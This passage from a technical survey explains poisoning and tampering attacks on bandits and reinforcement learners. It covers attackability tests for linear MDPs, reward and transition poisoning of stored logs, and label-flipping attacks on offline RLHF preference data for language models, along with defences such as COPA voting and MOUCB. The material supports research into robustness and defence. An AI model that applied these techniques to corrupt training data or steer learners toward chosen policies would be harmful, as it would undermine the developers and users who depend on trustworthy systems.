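In a combinatorial bandit, the learner chooses a combination of things. For example, a navigation app picks a route made up of several roads and then records the delay on each. Two routes can share a road, so here too the attacker can't always change one option without affecting another.

Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, tighten the definition of a cheap attack by requiring it to succeed within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of roads. They needed this requirement because a city has vastly more routes than roads, and an attack that dealt with each route separately could cost more than T. They also measure cost by how many outcomes the attacker alters, whatever the size of each change.

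Their attacker reports the worst possible delay for every road outside the target route and doesn't change the delays on the target's roads. If the target then looks strictly better than every other route, the attack works against any learner with a suitable regret guarantee. If some other route still looks strictly better, there is a learner that picks the target in at most half of the rounds, whatever an attacker limited to a small amount of corruption does.

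Suppose delays run from 0 to 1 and the target route has three roads with an average delay of 0.5 each, for a total of 1.5. If a single direct road joins the same two places, the attacker can't report a delay of more than 1 for it, so the direct road still looks faster. This can't happen when the learner has to choose a spanning tree, which links every point in a network without loops. All spanning trees of a network have the same number of links, so swapping one of the target's links for another that appears to have the maximum delay never reduces the total. Lists of search results are almost always open to attack too.

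Balasubramanian and colleagues tried this on a network from the photo site Flickr, with 1,892 nodes and 7,052 links. When the target was a path that failed their test, the total amount of tampering required grew in proportion to the number of rounds, and the learner hardly ever chose the path. For randomly generated targets, the total levelled off and the learner kept choosing the target.

In linear bandits, an attacker who doesn't know the environment can succeed whenever an attacker who knows it can. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a combinatorial bandit where this fails, with many candidate targets of which only one can be attacked successfully. An attacker who knows which one can target it directly, but one who doesn't must get the learner to try the candidates one after another. To promote a candidate, the attacker has to undo its earlier work making that candidate look bad,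 and the learner collects more data on all the others in the meantime. Each reversal therefore takes about 1/ε times as many rounds as the last, where ε is a small number built into the example. With ε = 0.1, successive reversals take on the order of 10, 100, 1,000 rounds and so on.

The proof concerns one standard learner and one contrived environment. For spanning trees and ranked lists, almost any target works, so the attacker doesn't need to search for one.

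### The test for linear MDPs

*When Can You Poison Rewards?*, by Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, extends the test to problems with many steps. It covers linear MDPs, in which each pair of state and action has a list of d features, φ(s, a). The learner plays T episodes of H steps each. At step h,

- the mean reward is φ(s, a) · θₕ, meaning the sum of the features, each multiplied by its parameter in θₕ;
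- the chance of moving to state s′ is a weighted average of d fixed distributions over next states, with the features as the weights.

The Q-values are therefore also linear in the features, as *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) shows. This lets the learner estimate d numbers per step instead of a table entry for every state-action pair. An ordinary table is the special case in which every pair has its own feature, and a linear bandit is the case with one step.

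The target policy is π†. The test looks for false parameters θ†ₕ, one set for each step h, that maximize ε subject to three conditions. The first two apply to every state s that π† can reach at step h.

1. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ. The rewards on the target's path stay as they are, so the attacker pays nothing while the learner follows it.
2. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a, where Q† is the Q-function under the false rewards. Leaving the path always looks worse by at least ε.
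3. The length of θ†ₕ is at most √d, which keeps the false rewards on a similar scale to the true ones.

For a fixed policy, each Q-value is a weighted sum of the reward parameters, so the problem is a convex quadratic program. Standard software can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions. An attack with a total change of o(T) exists if and only if the best ε is positive.

The third condition can decide whether the attack succeeds. If article B is removed from the news site, false parameters of 0.4 for sport and 1.0 for politics keep C at 0.56 and lower A to 0.4, so C leads. Their length is 1.08, within the limit of √2 ≈ 1.41. Wang and colleagues cap the length at 1 and choose LinUCB's settings so that its estimates stay within the cap. With that cap, the parameter for sport can't go below 0.6 while C stays at 0.56, so A still beats C and the attack fails. A learner is therefore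 harder to fool when its settings reflect a known limit on the size of the true parameters.

The new proof uses LSVI-UCB as the learner that resists attack. After each episode, LSVI-UCB fits Q-values to its data by regression, working backwards from the last step, and adds a bonus for state-action pairs it has little data on. It has no built-in defence against attacks, but the proof changes one of its settings. The original algorithm applies a constant penalty to large estimates, while the version in the proof applies one that grows with the number of episodes. This version is still a no-regret learner, but the result doesn't automatically cover LSVI-UCB as people normally run it.

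A best margin of exactly zero means some other action ties with the target's. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count this as robust because they require the target to be strictly better. Balasubramanian and colleagues leave the case undecided because the result depends on how the learner breaks ties.

The theorem also counts an attack as successful only if the learner follows the target policy in every state on its path, in all but o(T) episodes. An attacker who settles for half of the episodes, or for a policy much like the target, may succeed where the test predicts failure. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues partly deal with this by letting the attacker name several acceptable actions for each state. This works only if all the resulting policies visit the same states. Otherwise the attacker has to run a separate test for each policy.

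This test checks whether the total change can stay small, whereas the thresholds for Q-learning limited the size of each change. It also covers an example from Rangi and colleagues in which the best margin is −0.1 and bounded reward changes alone can't enforce the target.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment can again work in two stages, with a total change on the order of T^(3/4). The guarantee is weaker than for linear bandits because it assumes a particular type of learner and enough varied data from the first stage. If the method finds no attack, a different attack might still exist.

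### Predictions for simulated control tasks

Few real tasks are linear MDPs. To apply the test to more realistic tasks, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, a method that Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning*. CTRL trains neural networks to find features in which a task's rewards and transitions are approximately linear. The features it finds vary from run to run, and the same task tested as attackable with some sets of features and robust with others.

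For each of three tasks, they collected 100 sets of features that the test called attackable and 100 that it called robust. They then attacked an ordinary learner on each set for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the learned model. They obtained the target policies by training agents on altered rewards.

| Task | Target behaviour | Called attackable: attack reached its goal | Called robust: attack failed |
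|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Run backwards | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | Climb the opposite hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | Hold the pendulum out sideways | 97% | 93% |

To check whether the attacker's changes tapered off, they also extended a straight line from the early part of the running total of changes. The total fell below this line in every case the test classified as attackable, and stayed above it in 92% to 95% of the cases it classified as robust.

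The test was therefore wrong more often when it labeled a case "robust", since 7% to 12% of the attacks on those cases reached their goal. Some of these successes may not contradict the theorem, which rules out only attacks that make small changes in total. In a run of fixed length, an attacker can also succeed by making large changes throughout. The standard for success was also fairly loose. On HalfCheetah, the attack counted as a success if the robot's average speed was negative.

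One task can get both verdicts, so a verdict applies to a set of features and not to the task itself. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say there may be no guarantee for the original, nonlinear environment. To get enough cases of each kind, they stopped CTRL early and tuned its settings by hand, which may have produced poor features. A learner with poor features may struggle to learn any policy, including the attacker's, which would look like robustness.

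Their plots of the learner's progress instead show the distance between the weights of its neural network and those of the target policy's network. In the attackable cases this distance shrank towards zero, which is good evidence that the policies had become alike. In the robust cases it stayed large, but this is weak evidence that the attack failed, because two networks with very different weights can behave identically. The percentages in the table are better evidence of failure, since they come from the agents' behaviour.

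An attacker or a designer who runs the test on estimated quantities also needs to know how much estimation errors can affect the verdict. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked this on randomly generated linear MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. When the true margin was above 0.1 or below −0.1, the verdict was right at least 98% of the time after they added noise to the reward parameters. For margins closer to zero, accuracy fell to 60% at the highest noise level. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, but even a little noise in the features often did. This is a serious weakness when the features come from CTRL, which can only approximate them.

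## Poisoning stored datasets and human preferences

An attacker who edits a stored dataset can see every record before changing any, and so can calculate the smallest set of changes needed. The learner is also less able to recover than it would be online, because it has only the data in the log. An online bandit that has underestimated an arm's reward may pull that arm again and correct the estimate.

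### Editing a day's clicks

A news site may use one fixed policy all day and update it at night from the day's clicks. Liu and Shroff also studied an attacker who edits the clicks just before the update. The attacker knows which bandit algorithm the site runs, and solves this problem:

minimise the sum of the squared changes to the rewards,

subject to: target's new average ≥ every other arm's new average + ξ,

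where ξ is a small lead that rules out ties. The number of records for each arm is fixed, so the averages depend linearly on the changes. This makes the problem a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. A solution always exists, because the attacker can lower the other arms as far as necessary.

In a small example, two arms have 100 recorded rewards each. The rival averages 0.6, the target averages 0.5, and ξ is 0.01, so the attacker has to shift the averages by 0.11 relative to each other. The sum of squared changes is smallest when the attacker lowers each of the rival's rewards by 0.055 and raises each of the target's by 0.055, which gives averages of 0.545 and 0.555. That sum is 200 × 0.055² = 0.605. Lowering only the rival's rewards, by 0.11 each, would raise it to 1.21, because squaring gives large changes more weight. If the rewards are clicks, recorded as 1 for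 a click and 0 otherwise, the attacker can get the same lead by changing six of the rival's 60 ones to zeros and five of the target's 50 zeros to ones.

Raising the target's rewards is usually a mistake in an online attack, but it can make sense in a stored log, which holds a fixed number of the target's records that the attacker has to alter only once. It can even require less total change than lowering the rival's rewards. If the log held 900 rewards for the rival and 100 for the target, the best attack would lower each of the rival's by 0.011 and raise each of the target's by 0.099.

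A stored log has one disadvantage for the attacker in that it already holds all of the rival's rewards, whereas an online learner under attack soon stops collecting them. If each arm in the first example had 200 records instead of 100, the total change would double from 11 to 22.

The method also works on UCB and Thompson sampling. For UCB, the attacker adds each arm's exploration bonus to its average. The bonuses are known because the counts are fixed. For Thompson sampling, the attacker limits the probability that any rival looks better than the target in the next random draw. Liu and Shroff ran 1,000 trials with five arms and 1,000 rounds, always targeting the worst arm, and every attack succeeded. They measured the size of each attack as the square root of the summed squared changes to the rewards, divided by the same measure of the original rewards. This ratio stayed below 10% for epsilon-greedy,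 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. UCB is probably the easiest to attack because its bonuses keep the arms' totals close together, so a small edit can put the target on top.

### Changing the rewards in a log

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) extended this to problems with many states. The learner first estimates the environment from the log, using the observed frequencies as transition probabilities and the average recorded reward for each action in each state as the reward for that action. It then computes the best policy for that estimated environment. The attacker knows the learner's method and the whole log, but changes only the rewards. The new rewards have to satisfy three conditions.

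1. The learner's estimate for each state and action is the average of the altered rewards.
2. Q(s, a) equals that estimate plus γ times the expected Q-value of the target action in the next state.
3. In every state, the target action's Q-value is at least ε above that of any other action.

The maximum in the usual Bellman equation isn't linear, but the third condition makes the target action the best one, so its value can replace the maximum. All three conditions are then linear, and the attacker again has a convex problem that software can solve exactly.

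An attack exists for any target policy if the log contains every action in every state at least once. One crude attack makes the rewards average (1 − γ)ε for every target action and −γε for every other action, so that the target actions are worth ε and all others 0.

Ma and colleagues also bounded the size of the changes. Let Δ be the target action's largest shortfall in value in any state, plus ε. The attacker must change at least one reward by (1 − γ)/2 · Δ or more, but never has to change any reward by more than (1 + γ)/2 · Δ. The same two factors appear in the thresholds for attacks on Q-learning, because both results depend on how far a change in rewards can move the Q-values.

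In one of their experiments, the attacker wanted an agent crossing a grid to reach its goal through two cells with a reward of −10 each. The attack needed changes to the rewards of size 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards (both are square roots of summed squares). In a second grid, where the attacker steered the agent to a more distant goal, the figures were 0.38 and 11.09.

When the attacker instead minimised the sum of absolute changes, it had to alter only one reward in the first grid, adding 3.27 to the reward for choosing "up" at the goal. The agent stays at the goal forever and could collect this reward repeatedly, so arriving sooner became worth the two penalties. However, the log contained each action in each state only once, so a single record determined the learner's estimate. With a hundred records of that action, the total change would have to be a hundred times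 as large.

The last experiment used a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear motion and quadratic losses. The controller learned to drive a simulated vehicle from a log of 400 steps. The attacker moved the vehicle's destination from (0, 0) to (0, 1) with reward changes of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. Another version of the attack altered only 10 of the 400 rewards. The controller fits one quadratic function to all its data, so a few false rewards can affect its behaviour everywhere. This also means the attacker can impose only policies that are optimal for some quadratic loss.

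### Changing where actions lead

Some attackers can't change the rewards but can influence what happens after an action. In stock control, for example, someone who manipulates supply or demand changes the result of each order. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) covers attackers who can change rewards, transition probabilities or both. In its offline setting, the victim is given the altered environment and computes the best policy for it. The results also apply to learners that estimate the environment from logged data.

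The target policy has to outperform every other policy by a set margin. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the attacker has to check only the policies that differ from the target in a single state. With 20 states and two actions, that means checking 20 policies instead of more than a million.

Letting the attacker change transitions as well as rewards makes the problem non-convex. In a convex problem, any blend of two successful attacks also succeeds, and software can improve a solution step by step without getting stuck. The problem is convex when only the rewards change, because the transition probabilities are then known constants. When both can change, an action's value contains products of unknowns, such as the chance p of reaching a state times the value v of being there. Suppose an attack succeeds if p · v is at most 0.25. It succeeds with p = 1 and v = 0.25, and with p = 0.25 and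 v = 1. Halfway between these two attacks, p and v are both 0.625, so their product is about 0.39 and the attack fails.

The problem becomes convex again if the attacker leaves the rewards and transitions of the target actions unchanged. The value of every state under the target policy is then known, and the calculation splits into a small separate problem for each remaining action. On a chain of 100 states, Rakhsha and colleagues solved this version in 1.3 seconds, while an approximate solution to the full problem took 273 seconds.

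The full problem allowed attacks on the offline victim with much less manipulation. Against an online learner, however, the total manipulation grew in proportion to time because the attack also altered the target actions.

Changing only the transitions doesn't always work, because the attacker can send the learner only to existing states with their existing rewards. On a four-state chain, Rakhsha and colleagues found no successful attack of this kind once the required margin exceeded 0.75.

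### Neural networks trained on logs

When the learner is a neural network, the attacker can't write its training as a few linear conditions, and has to estimate which records matter most. A common guide is the temporal-difference error, or TD error,

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

which is the difference between what a record suggests an action is worth and what the network currently predicts. A record with a large TD error pulls harder on the network's weights.

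Earlier attackers picked the records with the largest errors and changed each by the same amount. *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Qiu, Zhao and Li, 2025) instead limits the sum of the squared changes across the whole dataset to a fixed budget. Within that budget, the attack maximises the sum of each record's error times the size of its change, which makes each change proportional to the record's error. With errors of 3 and 1 and a budget of 10, the best changes are 3 and 1, and the weighted sum is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. Two equal changes of about 2.24 would use the same budget but give a sum of only about 8.9.

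Qiu and colleagues tested the attack on four offline learning algorithms that controlled Walker2d, the simulated two-legged robot. The table gives the average score over five training runs, at the setting where their attack did the most damage.

| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Harmful changes, random records | Equal changes, high-error records | Changes proportional to error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
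| CQL | 3,718 | 3,152 | 2,129 | 929 | 681 |
| BCQ | 2,984 | 2,751 | 1,653 | 652 | 522 |
| BEAR | 2,763 | 2,526 | 1,524 | 565 | 411 |
| IQL | 1,779 | 1,746 | 1,587 | 1,291 | 1,197 |

For the first three algorithms, most of the damage comes from pushing records in a harmful direction and from choosing records with large errors. The new idea, sizing the changes in proportion to the errors, adds less. At another setting, it did slightly less damage than equal changes, leaving CQL with a score of 924 instead of 859. IQL lost only a third of its score, though its score was much lower to begin with.

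The calculation also measures a record's total influence by its TD error, which is only an approximation. Qiu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to detect, but they report no detection tests. Unlike Ma and colleagues' attack, theirs lowers the victim's score without teaching the victim a chosen policy.

### Making a bad policy look good

A hospital can't test a treatment policy on patients just to see how good it is, but it can estimate the policy's value from records of patients whom doctors treated in other ways. This is called off-policy evaluation. An attacker who alters these records could get a bad policy approved or a good one rejected without changing the policy itself.

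One family of methods, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. The weight is the probability of the recorded treatments under the new policy, divided by their estimated probability under the old one. If the new policy would certainly have made the same three choices, and the estimated probability of the doctors making each one is 0.5, the weight is 1/0.5³ = 8. If an attacker alters the patients' recorded states so that each estimate falls to 0.4, the weight rises to 15.6. The weights can become extremely large over long treatments.

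Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, built an attack that requires knowing the data, the policy and the evaluation method. It calculates how strongly the final estimate responds to each record, picks the most influential records, and changes each within a fixed limit. They tested the attack on five methods. BRM fits a Q-function to the data. PDIS, WIS and CPDIS use importance sampling, and WIS and CPDIS also rescale the weights to add up to one. WDR combines weights with a Q-function. The table gives the error the attack caused, as a percentage of the original estimate (95% intervals).

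| Task | BRM | PDIS | WIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 0.9–1.0 | 9–11 | 0.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 3.4–3.7 |
| HIV treatment | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.2 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0 | 0 | 26–27 |
| MountainCar | 0.05–0.07 | 98–100 | 100 | 47–99 | 0.02–0.03 |

On a fifth task, balancing a pole, the error for PDIS exceeded four billion per cent. Lobo and colleagues conclude that WIS and CPDIS usually resist poisoning best, probably because rescaling limits the weight of any one record. But both failed on MountainCar, where BRM and WDR were almost unaffected, and none of the five methods was safe on every task.

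The attacker could change each record by up to half the typical distance between two recorded states, so the changes weren't tiny. It is unclear how many records the attacker altered. In their introduction, Lobo and colleagues give the share as 3% to 5% for the largest errors, but their summary of these results lists it as α = 1.0, which would mean every record.

### Letting many policies vote

A defender of a stored dataset can limit the influence of each false record. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this by training many separate policies and letting them vote. The attacker in this setting may add, remove or replace whole trajectories (complete recorded runs) and may put anything in them.

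1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of u groups. The rule looks only at the trajectory itself, so changing one trajectory never moves another.
2. The defender trains a separate policy on each group.
3. In each state, every policy votes for an action, and the agent takes the action with the most votes.

Adding or removing a trajectory counts as one change because it affects one group, while replacing a trajectory counts as two because it can affect two groups. K changes can therefore corrupt at most K policies. Each corrupted policy can switch its vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the lead is more than 2K votes, the action can't change.

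Suppose 50 policies control a car by voting, and 30 vote to brake, 14 to accelerate and 6 to turn. If seven policies change their votes, braking still wins by at worst 23 to 21. The certificate covers seven added or removed trajectories, or three replaced ones, whatever they contain.

In some states a close vote decides the whole game, such as when the ball in Pong is about to reach the paddle. Wu and colleagues' second voting rule therefore adds up the votes from the last few states, and their third chooses how many states to include to get the clearest lead. Combining votes helps only if the same action is right in neighbouring states. In their tests, it raised the certified number of changes in Freeway, but often lowered it in the Atari game Breakout and in a motorway driving task.

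Certifying the agent's total reward requires more work. Wu and colleagues assume an environment without chance events and a fixed starting state. They run the agent once on the original data, then raise K until some action on its path could change. They follow every new path this allows and record the lowest total reward on any path as the guaranteed minimum for that K, then raise K again. They computed these minimums for all three tasks with three learning algorithms, and the agents tolerated the most changes in Freeway. More groups generally gave stronger guarantees.

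With 50 groups, though, no certificate can cover more than 25 changes, because 25 corrupted policies are half the vote. In a log of 10,000 trajectories, that is 0.25%. More groups would raise this limit, but each policy would then learn from less data. The certificate also guarantees only that the agent acts as it would have without the attack, so an agent with poor policies can be certified and still perform badly.

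Voting doesn't stop the attacks described earlier in this section if they spread their changes widely. COPA counts altered trajectories and ignores the size of each alteration, while Ma and colleagues measure the size of the changes and mostly ignore how many records they touch. An attacker who adjusts every reward by a tiny amount makes a small change by their measure but alters every trajectory, so COPA guarantees nothing. In *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later paper on certificates, Qiu and colleagues say their defense guarantees performance against local corruptions of the data.

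### Flipped preferences

Developers also train language models on stored human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the model learns to produce responses like the preferred ones. In offline RLHF, the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons collected beforehand. An attacker can poison this set by adding false comparisons or flipping labels so that the worse response is marked as preferred.

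Yang, Xu and Lai analyse label flips in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. The victim uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the model's policy π directly to fit the comparisons. For responses a and a′ to a prompt s, the loss is

−log S( o · h ), with h = β · [ log( π(a | s) / μ(a | s) ) − log( π(a′ | s) / μ(a′ | s) ) ].

Here μ is the model before this training, β is a positive constant, and S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The label o is 1 if the person preferred a and −1 if the person preferred a′. Training lowers the sum of these losses plus a penalty for moving the model's parameters too far.

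Flipping a label changes the sign of o. If h is 1 and the person preferred a, the loss is 0.31 with the true label and 1.31 with the flipped one. The flip always adds o · h to the loss, where o is the value before the flip. Yang, Xu and Lai assume a log-linear policy, which describes each response by fixed features and learns one weight per feature. This makes h linear in the weights, so a flipped label adds the same slope to the loss throughout training. That slope is β times the difference between the two responses' features, with a sign that depends on the label.

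This lets the attacker plan the whole attack before any training takes place.

1. The attacker chooses target weights and computes the slope of the honest loss there, g.
2. For each comparison, the attacker computes the slope that a flip would add.
3. The attacker looks for the smallest set of flips whose added slopes sum to −g.

Training stops where the total slope is zero, so it now stops at the target. Finding the smallest set of flips is hard in general, as there are 2ⁿ ways to flip n labels. One of the paper's two algorithms, BAL-A, turns the task into a search for a nearby point in a grid-like structure called a lattice, and is practical only for small datasets. The other, BMP-A, repeatedly picks the flip that changes the slope most nearly in the direction still needed.

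Yang, Xu and Lai tested both algorithms, BAL-A and BMP-A, on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They chose some labels at random, added up the slopes that flipping them would produce, and used the algorithms to recover the flips from the sum. With 7 flips among 50 comparisons, both algorithms recovered exactly those seven, BAL-A in 0.69 seconds and BMP-A in about 0.0001 seconds. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the policy a distance of 0.224 from the one trained on the original labels. Across the tests on this dataset, the retrained policies were about 0.012 from their targets. BMP-A also handled a larger set of 401 comparisons with 10 flips, and did better when the comparisons' slopes pointed in very different directions.

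The researchers chose the flip rates of 14% and 2.5%, which are not estimates of what a real attacker would need. The target policies came from random flips, so a solution was guaranteed to exist. An attacker with a particular harmful policy in mind might find that no set of flips produces it. The victim was also a log-linear model, whereas in a full language model the effect of a flip changes as training proceeds.

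The same mathematics gives a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. If the features have length at most 1, each flip adds a slope of length at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least |g|/(2β) flips, where |g| is the length of g. With |g| = 3 and β = 0.1, that is 15 flips. A varied set of comparisons is harder to poison because flips that point in different directions add up more slowly. A hundred flips of length 0.2 reach a total length of 20 if they all point the same way, but only 2 if they are all at right angles to one another.

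A larger dataset should also make the attack harder. The slope g sums contributions from every honest comparison, so for a given target it will usually grow in proportion to the dataset, and the minimum number of flips grows with it. Yang, Xu and Lai report that in 2025 Nika and colleagues proved a similar result for added comparisons. To mislead offline RLHF in this way, the attacker must add false comparisons in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

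## Replacing the agent's actions

When an attacker replaces actions, the policy may choose well, but the environment receives a different action. For example, a controller orders gentle braking and the car brakes hard. Attacks on observations, by contrast, have to make the policy choose badly. An attacker can replace the actions of either a frozen policy or a learner, so the two can be compared under the same tampering.

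### Policies that expect interference

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two kinds of interference, each with a strength α between 0 and 1.

- In the probabilistic version, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability α. This resembles a sudden push.
- In the noisy version, the environment always receives the blend (1 − α) · a + α · b, where a is the agent's action and b the adversary's. This resembles a steady force, such as extra weight on a robot.

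Both versions are two-player games in which the agent tries to maximise the total reward and the adversary tries to minimise it. In the probabilistic version only one player acts at each step, so neither has to guess the other's move. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, write the best worst-case value of a state as

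V(s) = (1 − α) · max Q(s, a) + α · min Q(s, b),

where Q is the immediate reward plus the expected V of the next state. If the best action is worth 10, the worst is worth 2 and α is 0.1, the state is worth 9.2. The agent can play optimally without randomness.

In the noisy version, the agent sometimes does better by choosing its action at random than by always playing the same one. Suppose α is 0.5, actions range from −1 to 1, and the reward is the blended action's distance from zero. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary can play −1 and reduce the reward to 0, and it can cancel any other fixed action in the same way. If the agent instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average reward is 0.5 whichever action the adversary plays.

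For the probabilistic game, Tessler and colleagues gave an algorithm that alternates between computing the agent's best policy against the current adversary and choosing the adversary's most harmful action in each state, judged by the current values. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Their version for neural networks has no such guarantee.

The agent has to avoid states where one wrong action is disastrous. Making its policy respond smoothly to observations doesn't help, because this attacker bypasses the policy. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff between the start and the goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and a fall gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves and passes ten cells at the cliff's edge. If an adversary takes over 20% of the moves and always steps towards the cliff, the agent gets past those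 cells without falling only 11% of the time. Walking one row further from the edge adds two moves and gives the agent a chance to recover from a push. In their tests, a learner that trained with α = 0.2 generally received much more reward under interference than an ordinary one.

### Planned attacks on a frozen robot

Tessler and colleagues tested their simulated robots with random actions and altered body weights, not with trained attackers. Their agents outperformed ordinarily trained ones in most tasks, even without interference. One exception was balancing a pole, where the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn.

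*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder test, in which the attacker adds a bounded disturbance to each motor command. Finding the worst attacker of a frozen policy means solving an ordinary MDP, as it did for false observations. The table gives scores on Ant, the four-legged robot. The short-sighted attack picks each disturbance as if it were the last, while the planned attack takes later disturbances into account.

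| Training method | No attack | Random disturbance | Short-sighted attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (ordinary training) | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 |
| Tessler and colleagues' method | 705 | 439 | 184 | 56 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 6,228 | 5,793 | 4,928 | 2,853 |

Random disturbances hardly affected the ordinary agent, but planned ones of the same maximum size lowered its score by 87%. Tessler and colleagues' method did very badly here even without an attack, contrary to their own results. They had compared it with DDPG, an older algorithm than TD3, which may explain part of the difference.

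Nie and colleagues train their agent without a separate adversary. It learns an ordinary Q-function and a second one that assumes the worst disturbance at every future step, and it improves its policy on a weighted mix of the two. The planned attack still cut its score by more than half. The attack and the defence rely on the same kind of Q-function, so a differently designed attacker might do more damage.

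### Swapping a bandit's arm

Liu and colleagues train their agent with an algorithm that is given the adversary's moves and records each result under the action the environment received. The victim in Liu and Lai (2020), *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, does not have access to the adversary's moves.

1. The learner picks an arm.
2. The attacker may send a different arm to the environment.
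3. The environment draws a reward from the arm it received.
4. The learner credits that reward to the arm it picked.

The attack cost is the number of swaps. If the earlier example, with a target arm at 0.5 and a rival at 0.6, also has a poor arm at 0.2, the attacker can send the poor arm whenever the learner picks the rival. The learner's average for the rival approaches 0.2, so the target looks best. If the learner's regret grows like log T, the attacker has to act only about log T times, as in the oracle attack on rewards.

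An attacker who doesn't know the means has to find the worst arm. It can keep honest averages, because it knows which arm really produced each reward. Liu and Lai have it send the arm with the lowest value of

honest average − √[ (2σ²/N) · log( π²KN² / 3δ ) ],

where N is the number of times the environment has received that arm. This is UCB in reverse, since the attacker explores in search of the worst arm. Against a UCB learner, the number of swaps is at most on the order of

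K · (K + G) · σ² · log T / Δ².

Here Δ is the target's mean minus the worst arm's mean. G is the sum, over every arm except the worst, of Δ divided by the difference between that arm's mean and the worst arm's. In one of their simulations, ten arms had means from 0.1 to 1.0, the target's mean was 0.2, and σ was 0.1. With its constants included, the bound is about 27,000 swaps in ten million rounds, or less than 0.3%.

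The attack fails if the target is the worst arm, because every swap then draws a reward from an arm at least as good. With two arms, the attacker therefore can't make the worse one look better, although an attacker who alters rewards can. Liu and Lai also proved that if the attacker makes on the order of log T swaps, UCB will pull other arms at least on the order of T^α times, for any α below 9/(64K). With ten arms that limit is about 0.014, and ten million to that power is only 1.25, so the bound is weak for runs of realistic length, and the simpler argument about what a swap can do is more convincing.

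Their defence, MOUCB, requires an upper limit A on the number of swaps. After N pulls of an arm, the attacker can have moved its average by at most A/N times the gap between the best and worst arms. MOUCB pulls every arm 2A times, makes a generous estimate of that gap, and widens each arm's exploration bonus to allow for the largest possible shift, as the C/n margin does for corrupted rewards. For fixed gaps between the arms, its regret is on the order of log T or A, whichever is larger.

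In a simulation with ten arms and ten million rounds, the attacker could make at most 2,000 swaps, and MOUCB was set to tolerate 3,000. MOUCB therefore pulled each arm equally often for the first 60,000 rounds. It did almost as well as UCB without an attack, even when the attacker knew the arms' mean rewards.

### Swapping actions over many steps

Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, extended the attack to episodes of H steps. Whenever the learner departs from the target policy, an attacker who knows the environment substitutes the worst action, the one with the lowest expected total reward if the learner follows the target policy afterwards. Let Δmin be the smallest gap in expected total reward between the target action and the worst action, across all states and steps. Each departure appears to the learner to lower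 its expected total reward by at least Δmin, so a learner with regret R(T) departs at most R(T)/Δmin times on average, and the attacker makes one swap each time.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment has to estimate each action's value under the target policy, but the learner keeps departing from that policy. When it does, the LCB-H attack substitutes the target action with probability 1 − 1/H and the action that looks worst with probability 1/H. It then reweights the episodes where it substituted the target action to estimate the target policy's value. With H = 10, each substitution of the target action multiplies an episode's weight by 10/9, so nine substitutions raise it to only 2.6 and no single episode dominates the estimate.

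The corrections also make departures look less harmful, so the learner departs more often. The main terms of the bound on swaps are

H · R(T)/Δmin + 307 · S · A · H⁴ · log(2SAT/p) / Δmin²,

where S is the number of states, A is now the number of actions, and p sets the chance that the bound fails. Liu and Lai tested the attack with 10 states, 5 actions and a billion ten-step episodes. The second term alone exceeds the ten billion steps in that run, so the bound guarantees nothing there. The experiment is better evidence, since the number of swaps grew only like log T against all three learners tested.

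This attack needs a list of actions to choose from. In *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended it to continuous actions, such as steering angles. Their attacker repeatedly divides the range of actions into smaller regions and searches for the worst one. It accepts any action close enough to the target, and the number of swaps still grows more slowly than T if the learner adapts well to a changing environment.

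### When one kind of tampering isn't enough

Liu and Lai assume that the target action is better than the worst action in every state. Rangi and colleagues drop that assumption and ask whether an attacker could enforce any target policy. As in the oracle attack, the attacker must not change target actions or their rewards.

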